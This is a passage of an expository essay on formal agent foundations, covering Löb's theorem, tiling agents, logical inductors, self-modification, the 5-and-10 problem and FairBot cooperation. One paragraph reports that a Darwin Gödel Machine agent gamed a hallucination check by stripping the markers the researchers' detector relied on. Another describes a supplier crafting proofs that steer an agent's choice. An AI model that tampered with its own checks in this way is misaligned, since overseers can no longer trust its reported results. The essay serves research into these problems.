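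Suppose a sentence G is equivalent to "P(G) is less than ½", where P(G) is the probability the system assigns to G. If P(G) were below ½, the system would be certain of that, and so certain of G, making P(G) equal to 1. If P(G) were above ½, the system would be certain that G is false, making P(G) equal to 0. Both cases are contradictory, so P(G) is exactly ½. The system is certain that P(G) is very close to ½ but uncertain which side of ½ it falls on, and no contradiction follows.

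The system comes very close to defining truth for its own language, which PA cannot do. But Christiano and colleagues proved only that suitable probabilities exist, and no program can compute them. Benja Fallenstein later found that agents based on this logic can still fall into the procrastination paradox.

*Logical Induction*, by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI (2016), gave an algorithm for a related task, which is to assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve them day by day. The algorithm, called a logical inductor, treats each probability as the price of a bet that pays 1 if the statement is true. Its prices must not let any trader with an efficient strategy make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the inductor kept making an error that a fast program could detect, some trader could exploit it, so the inductor has to stop making the error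 in the long run.

This gives the inductor a kind of trust in its later self. If it supposes that next year it will assign some statement a probability above 90%, then under that supposition it assigns the statement a probability of at least about 90% today. The theorem blurs the boundary at 90% slightly so that sentences like G cause no trouble. This is close to "if I come to believe it, it is probably true", and the inductor does not need to know what it will believe. It also becomes practically certain that PA has no proof of a contradiction up to, say, 2^*n* symbols long, where *n* is the day, but its probability that PA has no such proof of any length never approaches 1.

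These guarantees hold only in the limit and do not establish by which day the trust becomes reliable. The inductor's early probabilities can be almost anything, so an agent that relied on them to approve a successor might make a mistake it could never correct. The algorithm is also far too slow to use.

### Trust as not wanting to interfere

The obstacle arises because Parent needs to prove that Child's conclusions are *true*. Parent can avoid it by proving something weaker, as Milawa does with its fidelity claims. If Parent's rule is "hand over to any successor that provably does what I would have done", it can approve a copy of itself, and many faster versions, without a reflection principle.

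The successors are then only as reliable as the original, as with Milawa's checkers. The rule also does not help with a successor that reaches better decisions by a new method, because it will not do what Parent would have done.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) instead defines trust by preference. One agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other agent when given the opportunity. The agents in the paper choose actions by expected utility and do not need proofs of safety, so Löb's theorem does not constrain them in the same way. They follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which recommends the action the agent would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it was in.

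The theorem is almost immediate for the version of UDT that chooses a response to every possible situation at once. Demski and colleagues assume that the world is fair, meaning that the reward depends on what an agent does and not on how its code produces that behaviour. Any plan that involves self-modification then has the same expected utility as some plan with the same outward behaviour and no self-modification, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent makes a single enormous decision and never has to trust a later one.

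Another version of UDT makes one choice at a time, and it can have a good reason to rewrite itself. Suppose such an agent chooses twice between a green and a red button, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times and nothing for choosing one of each. If it expects to choose red on the other occasion, it will choose red now, although it would earn more if it could rewrite itself to choose green both times. Any theorem about this version has to exclude such cases.

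In Demski and colleagues' most realistic theorem, the agent knows that its other decisions will come from the same rule but does not know what they will be. Under five assumptions, it still does not strictly prefer any self-modification. One assumption is that each modification changes the agent's response to only one situation. Another is that the agent rates a future best choice at least as highly as it would if it already knew what that choice was. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They describe their results as sketches.

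*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to weaken the chess-move assumption. If the agent's estimate falls short by a small amount ε, then self-modification can look better than the alternatives by at most ε, so the argument does not amplify the error. The manuscript also argues that, under further conditions, a learning agent's error shrinks to zero on average. Rare, large errors could still occur, however, and one bad rewrite may end the learning.

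Even the strongest of these theorems would not show that an agent is safe. An agent that wants to overdose patients may also want to stay as it is. "Does not strictly prefer" also allows a tie, in which case the agent may modify itself anyway. Once designers have established a good property some other way, the theorems give them reason to expect it to last.

### Whether people have a way round

People routinely trust their successors without proving that they will decide well. A doctor leaves her patients to a younger colleague, and she expects her own judgement to be sound next year. This suggests that human reasoning has some way to avoid the limit set by Löb's theorem.

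The usual reply is that people have no advantage that a program could not have. If a computer could in principle simulate a person's brain, then whatever the person does to trust a successor is a computation, and a formal agent could do it too. If human reasoning also meets the conditions of Löb's theorem, people face the same obstacle as the agent. Schmidhuber similarly expects people and Gödel machines to face the same fundamental limits when proofs are hard to find.

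The symmetry argument is sound, but it shows only that some program could trust its successors as people do, not how to write one. A program that copied human judgement would also have human error rates. The doctor avoids the obstacle because she never required a proof, and a program that copied her would have to do without one too. People have never had a guarantee, and the argument does not show how to get one.

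Error rates matter more to an agent that rewrites itself often. In an online debate about MIRI's work, a defender of the research imagined a person whose brain is emulated on a computer, so she can edit her own mind. He expected that if she made a billion changes using ordinary reasoning, she would end up with very different values or stop functioning. If she was careful, he thought, she would stop long before the billionth change because she could not be confident enough. Formal proof was the only way he knew to become confident enough about most of the changes. He added that he would consider the Löbian obstacle less important in practice if someone convinced him he was wrong about this.

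Suppose a person could edit her own mind, and every mistake was fatal. To have a 99% chance of surviving a billion independent changes, she would need a failure rate of about one in a hundred billion per change. No one achieves that by thinking carefully. But she could also keep backups, try each change on a copy and ask other people whether the copy still seemed like her. Mistakes that someone noticed would then not be fatal. The dangerous mistakes would be the ones that also damaged her ability or wish to notice them, such as a slight loss of concern about further changes.

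Proof would help her with some changes but not others, so both sides of the debate are partly right. If an engineer makes the emulation faster, a proof that it still computes exactly the same outputs would be enough for her to trust the change. This is a claim about behaviour, and proving it needs no reflection principle. But proving that she will still care about her children after a change to her memory would require a formula for "cares about her children", which nobody can write.

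### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Some researchers have dropped the demand for proof and rely on tests instead. Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues (2025) named their system the *Darwin Gödel Machine* after Schmidhuber's design, but they consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes are beneficial. Their system starts with a simple coding agent, a program that lets a language model read and edit files and run commands. It then repeatedly picks an agent from an archive, has that agent rewrite its own code, and tests the result on programming tasks. Any new agent that can still edit code goes into the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent, because it may lead to a better one.

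After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes included better tools for viewing and editing files. The system rewrote only the comparatively small program around the language model, whose weights stayed fixed.

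In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, the checked version of SWE-bench, and concluded that it no longer measured coding ability well. Leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. These flaws affect the Darwin Gödel Machine's improvement less than its final score, because the first and last agents used the same language model and faced the same kind of tests. The system also used these scores to choose which agents to develop, which is another reason for caution.

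In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to stop its agents from falsely claiming that they had used a tool. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers' detector relied on. A Gödel machine with the detector's score as its utility function could have made the same change, with a valid proof that it was an improvement, because such a proof doesn't check whether the goal was well chosen.

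A proof protects against rare failures, which tests easily miss. If a rewritten agent that controls a drug pump overdosed one patient in a million, it would pass a trial on 200 patients more than 99.9% of the time.

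## Proofs about one's own next action

An agent that chooses by searching for proofs may act on a theorem about its own next move, and doing so can make the theorem true. This can lead an agent with no false beliefs to make an obviously bad choice. It can also let two programs cooperate in a game where standard theory predicts they will not.

### How an agent proves that $10 is worth nothing

Suppose an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and cares only about how much money it gets. It looks for proofs of the form "if I take this bill, I get this much" and takes the bill with the highest proven payoff. The program below is a small example of a design that *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) analyses.

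```
def world():
    return agent()

def agent():
    best_bill, best_pay = None, -1
    for bill in [5, 10]:
        for pay in [0, 5, 10]:
            if provable("if agent() = {bill}, then world() = {pay}"):
                if pay > best_pay:
                    best_bill, best_pay = bill, pay
                break
    return best_bill
```

The agent's payoff is the value of the bill it takes. For each bill, the agent tries the payoffs 0, 5 and 10 in that order and records the first one it can prove. We assume that provable() always correctly reports whether PA has a proof, although no real program could do this.

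PA easily proves "if the agent takes $10, it gets $10" from the code of world(), and likewise for $5. The agent takes the $5, although we would expect it to record 5 and 10 and take the $10. Let P be the sentence "the agent does not take $10".

1. Suppose P has a proof. Then "if the agent takes $10, it gets $0" has one too, because an implication with a false premise is true.
2. The agent tries 0 first, so it records a payoff of 0 for the $10 bill.
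3. It has already recorded a payoff for the $5 bill. This is 5, or 0 if PA happens to prove that as well.
4. The $10 bill replaces the $5 bill only if its recorded payoff is higher, and 0 is not higher. So the agent takes the $5, and P is true.
5. These steps use only the code and the derivability conditions, so PA proves □P → P.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.

Since P does have a proof, the agent records 0 for the $10 bill and takes the $5.

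The agent remains consistent. PA proves both "if the agent takes $10, it gets $10" and "if the agent takes $10, it gets $0", which would conflict only if the agent took the $10. Together they correctly imply that it does not. The second theorem, which researchers call spurious, is true only because its premise is false, but the agent needs to know what *would* happen if it took the $10.

PA can prove □P → P here without assuming that its own proofs are reliable, because the agent's code makes P true whenever P has a proof.

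### Why more thinking does not help

*Embedded Agency* describes a similar agent that takes the $10 by default and switches to the $5 only if it proves that the $5 pays more. Its proof search has a time limit, but it still always takes the $5 if the limit is long enough. Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem explains why the time limit does not prevent this.

An obvious remedy is to look at short proofs first, which works here because the genuine proof about the $10 is very short. But Slepnev (2012) points out in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* that this can fail if the world does a long calculation before paying the $10. The genuine proof is then longer because it has to include that calculation, while the spurious one doesn't need to.

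In Slepnev's main example, an agent receives a proof from another program, checks it and, if it is valid, takes the action it recommends. Slepnev constructs a supplier whose valid proof makes the agent take $5 instead of $10. The pump agent could safely accept invariants from an untrusted language model because its checker rejected bad ones and the invariants did not change what the pump did. A checker does not provide the same protection when an agent acts on a proof about its own choice, because the supplier can pick a theorem that the agent will make true.

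Agents like Parent and Child, which act only after proving that an action achieves a goal, avoid the problem. *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* (Fallenstein, 2013) explains that they need a theorem of the form "if I take this action, the goal is achieved" only for the action they actually take, so the "if" part is true. An agent that accepts any payoff of at least $7 is safe for the same reason. An agent is vulnerable when it compares its options, even if these are only a new action and a fallback.

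### Doing whatever it proves it will not do

The spurious theorem came from a proof that the agent would not take the $10. Vladimir Nesov suggested a rule that prevents such proofs, and Slepnev (2011) set out the resulting algorithm in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*:

1. If PA proves that the agent will not take some action, take that action immediately.
2. Otherwise, for each action, find a payoff for which PA proves "if the agent takes this action, it gets this payoff".
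3. Take the action with the highest payoff.

Slepnev calls the first step "playing chicken with the universe." If PA is sound, this step never applies. If it did, the agent would take an action that PA had proved it would not take, so PA would have proved something false.

The agent cannot find a spurious proof that taking the $10 pays nothing. Combined with the ordinary proof that taking the $10 pays $10, it would prove that the agent does not take the $10, and no proof of that exists. The agent therefore records payoffs of $5 and $10 and takes the $10.

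The agent also cannot prove that it will take the $10. If PA proved this, it would also prove that the agent does not take the $5, and the first step would then make the agent take the $5. We proved above that the agent takes the $10 by assuming that PA is sound, and a second program can prove the same thing if it has that assumption as an axiom. An outside observer can therefore know the agent's next action even when the agent, with access to the same code, cannot prove it.

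Adding the new axiom to the agent's own system would not help, because the first step would then search for proofs in the enlarged system. As long as that system is sound, the same argument applies.

Slepnev first wrote that breaking the rule would make the formal system inconsistent, then changed this to "unsound" after a reader's correction. The difference matters for an agent that reasons from PA plus the false axiom "PA proves a contradiction". Its system proves that every sentence has a proof, and so proves that the first step will apply to whichever action the agent checks first. If the agent checks the $10 first, the system proves that the agent takes the $10 and therefore does not take the $5. The agent finds the proof that it does not take the $5, and so takes the $5. Its system is consistent (if PA is), but has proved a falsehood about the agent's next action.

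Benson-Tilsen shows that the order of the search can replace the first step. If the agent above tries the payoffs in the order 10, 5, 0, it takes the $10. For agents of this simple kind, starting with the highest possible payoff for every action is the only order that guarantees the best choice in every such world.

### What the repair leaves unsolved

Benson-Tilsen is not fully satisfied with the repair, because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether the agent would keep the first step if it could edit its own code. In Slepnev's algorithm, the agent gives up if it can't prove a payoff for one of its actions.

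A real agent must also stop searching eventually. PA can then prove what the agent will do by following its whole run, but the agent cannot find that proof in time. The first step can exclude only proofs up to the length it checks. A spurious proof and a genuine one combine into a proof slightly longer than the two together, so the first step must search more than twice as far as the second to guarantee finding the combined proof. With these limits, the argument needs only PA's consistency, because PA can check by calculation what a finite run does.

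But the second step must also search far enough to find the honest proofs, and the agent has no general way to calculate how far. Slepnev calls the limit "a magic constant". If it is too low, the agent finds no payoff for an action whose consequences take a long calculation to establish, but a high limit makes the search impractically slow.

The difficulty remains if the agent uses probabilities instead of proofs. The expected payoff of an action is an average over the cases in which the agent takes it, and if the agent is certain that it won't, there are no such cases. An agent can avoid that certainty by allowing for hardware faults, but its estimate may still be unreasonable. *Embedded Agency* describes an agent that almost always goes left and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to be disastrous, because in its model only a damaged agent would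 do so. If it goes left for this reason, it is making a mistake that it will never discover.

Logical inductors, which treat probabilities as the prices of bets, have the same problem. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a trader that bets that an action would turn out badly. The agent then avoids the action, which cancels the bet, so the trader loses nothing and can make the same bet the next day.

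One attempted fix is to have the agent occasionally take each action at random. If it faces similar choices often enough, it can learn what the neglected actions do. This is reasonable when the agent is choosing between bills, but it could be dangerous when the choice is a dose of painkiller.

*5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* proposes instead that the agent reason about copies of itself that are each forced to take a different action. It can then see that a copy forced to take the $10 gets $10. Benson-Tilsen considers a similar method and agrees that it would give the right payoffs when only the action matters. But he wants agents that can recognize other copies of themselves and reason about what they will do. If forcing one copy to act leaves the others unchanged, the agent misses that they will all choose alike.

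### Two programs that cooperate by proof

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so standard game theory predicts that both will defect.

Now suppose the players are programs that can read each other's code. A program could cooperate only with exact copies of itself, but then a changed comment in the code would be enough to end cooperation. It could simulate its opponent, but two such programs would simulate each other for ever. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, study a program called FairBot that looks for a proof instead:

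```
def fairbot(opponent):
    if provable("opponent(fairbot) = cooperate"):
        return cooperate
    return defect
```

Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, even though each seems to be waiting for the other, which suggests that both searches will fail and both programs will defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what happens in a version of this case, and all of them either guessed wrong or gave an invalid argument.

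Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first".

1. PA proves □B → A and □A → B, because each program cooperates if it finds a proof that the other does.
2. PA proves □(A and B) → (□A and □B), because a proof of both statements gives a proof of each.
3. So PA proves □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A and B.

Both programs find the proof and cooperate, as Slepnev first proved. The mechanism is the same as in the $5 case, but here the designers want the theorem that the programs make true.

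The result depends on which action requires a proof. Suppose each program defects if it can prove that the other defects, and otherwise cooperates. Both programs then defect, by the same four steps with "defects" in place of "cooperates", even though this rule sounds more trusting.

If PA is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses this to show that two FairBots are in equilibrium. A designer who replaced one of them with a program that defects would get a payoff of 1 instead of 2.

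FairBots can also cooperate if they are written in different programming languages or use different formal systems. Barasz and colleagues note that this works even if one uses PA plus an axiom that PA is inconsistent and the other uses PA plus an axiom that PA is consistent. Both systems contain PA, and the proof they need can be carried out in PA. But the FairBot with the false axiom would lose to a program that cooperates only if PA proves a contradiction, because it would prove that this opponent cooperates and so cooperate itself, while the opponent would defect.

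FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, when it could get 3 by defecting. To fix this, Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PA cannot prove that FairBot would do so, because PA cannot prove that FairBot will find no proof that the always-defecting program cooperates. PrudentBot therefore uses PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent for this second check, and it cooperates with FairBot and with itself.

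Critch proved that two FairBots with limited proof searches also cooperate once their limit on proof length is large enough. The programs and their limits can differ, as long as each program cooperates whenever it finds a suitable proof within its limit. That limit must include an allowance that grows somewhat faster than the length of the opponent's code.

Critch also considers two FairBots that print their answers at the same moment in separate rooms, so neither printed answer can affect the other. Each cooperates only because it has proved that the other will print "cooperate". A program that printed "defect" at the end would have different code, so no proof of its cooperation would exist and the other FairBot would not cooperate with it.

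### Whether people can predict their own choices

Philosophers have a similar dispute about people. Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn held that someone deciding what to do should not assign probabilities to what she will choose. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, distinguishes a weak thesis, that she must regard each option as a serious possibility, from a strong thesis, that she should not assign the individual options any probabilities.

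Levi's argument for the strong thesis uses bets. Suppose a woman prefers a $10 bill to a $5 bill, and someone offers her a bet that pays $1 if she takes the $10. She should be willing to pay up to $1 for the bet, because she can win it by taking the $10. If her betting odds measure her beliefs, she is certain that she will take the $10. By the weak thesis, taking the $5 is then no longer an option, so a theory of rational choice has nothing left to rule out.

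Levi does not say that assigning such probabilities is contradictory. He and Spohn hold that they do no useful work in deliberation.

Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, disputes both arguments. According to Levi, one of his objections is that her willingness to take the bill and the bet together does not show that she would accept the bet alone. If she doubts that she will take the $10, she may refuse a bet priced at $1, since she can at best break even. Levi replies that she has no room for such doubt, because she controls which bill she takes.

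Levi is right that an agent's control over her choice affects a bet on it, but this may mean only that bets are a poor measure of beliefs about one's own choices. Someone who has abandoned ten diets has good reason to think she will probably abandon the eleventh, even while she is deciding whether to start it. The belief is also useful, because it may lead her to keep biscuits out of the house.

Hájek rejects Levi's conclusion entirely in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* and suggests several uses for such probabilities. James Joyce also thinks that a deliberating person can have beliefs about what she will do, but he does not require them to match the evidence she had beforehand, because her decision gives her new evidence. He is closer to Levi than he first appears, because both hold that her past record does not settle what she should expect of herself while deciding.

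Hájek also asks whether a person should know more about her own mind than observers do. Liu and Price answer that she need not, because questions about her own mind are "transparent". When she asks herself what she will do, she considers the reasons for each action instead of looking for evidence about herself.

*Prediction and Decision* (2026) illustrates the difference between predicting an action and deciding on it with a volunteer whose brain contains a chip that lets scientists control his thoughts. They tell him they will send him for a walk at lunchtime, and he believes them, so he can predict that he will go without having decided to go.

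### The same limit or a similar one

The agent with Nesov's rule can never prove that it will not take any given action, so its proofs leave all its actions open, much as the weak thesis requires. In this respect it is similar to Levi's deliberator, and an observer may be able to predict the choice of either.

*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) suggests a limit that could apply to both formal agents and humans. If an agent is free to choose, its action may sometimes be impossible to predict, even with full information about the agent and its situation, and even if it does not choose at random. For example, the agent could hear the prediction and do the opposite. A stubborn person may do that, and Nesov's rule makes a program do it.

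But the arguments have different sources. The theorem about the agent depends on the agent's code reacting to proofs about the agent's actions. If the pump agent has ten units left and a request for three, PA can prove that it will give three. This proof is harmless because the pump's code never uses it. Levi's argument is about what probabilities are for, and would apply even to a mind that followed no formal system.

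The strong thesis even conflicts with what some formal agents need. An agent that averages over the cases in which it takes an action must assign that action a probability above zero, but Levi wants the deliberator to assign it no probability at all. He avoids this averaging by starting from the probability of each outcome given each action.

Certainty about their own choices also does less harm to people than to formal agents. A woman can be sure that she will take the $10 and still know that she would get $5 if she took the $5 instead. Her certainty doesn't lead her to conclude that the $5 bill is worthless. Soares and Fallenstein argue that agents that are part of their own environment need a way to reason about choices that are logically impossible for them. People seem to do this easily in simple cases, but nobody has found a satisfactory general way to program it.
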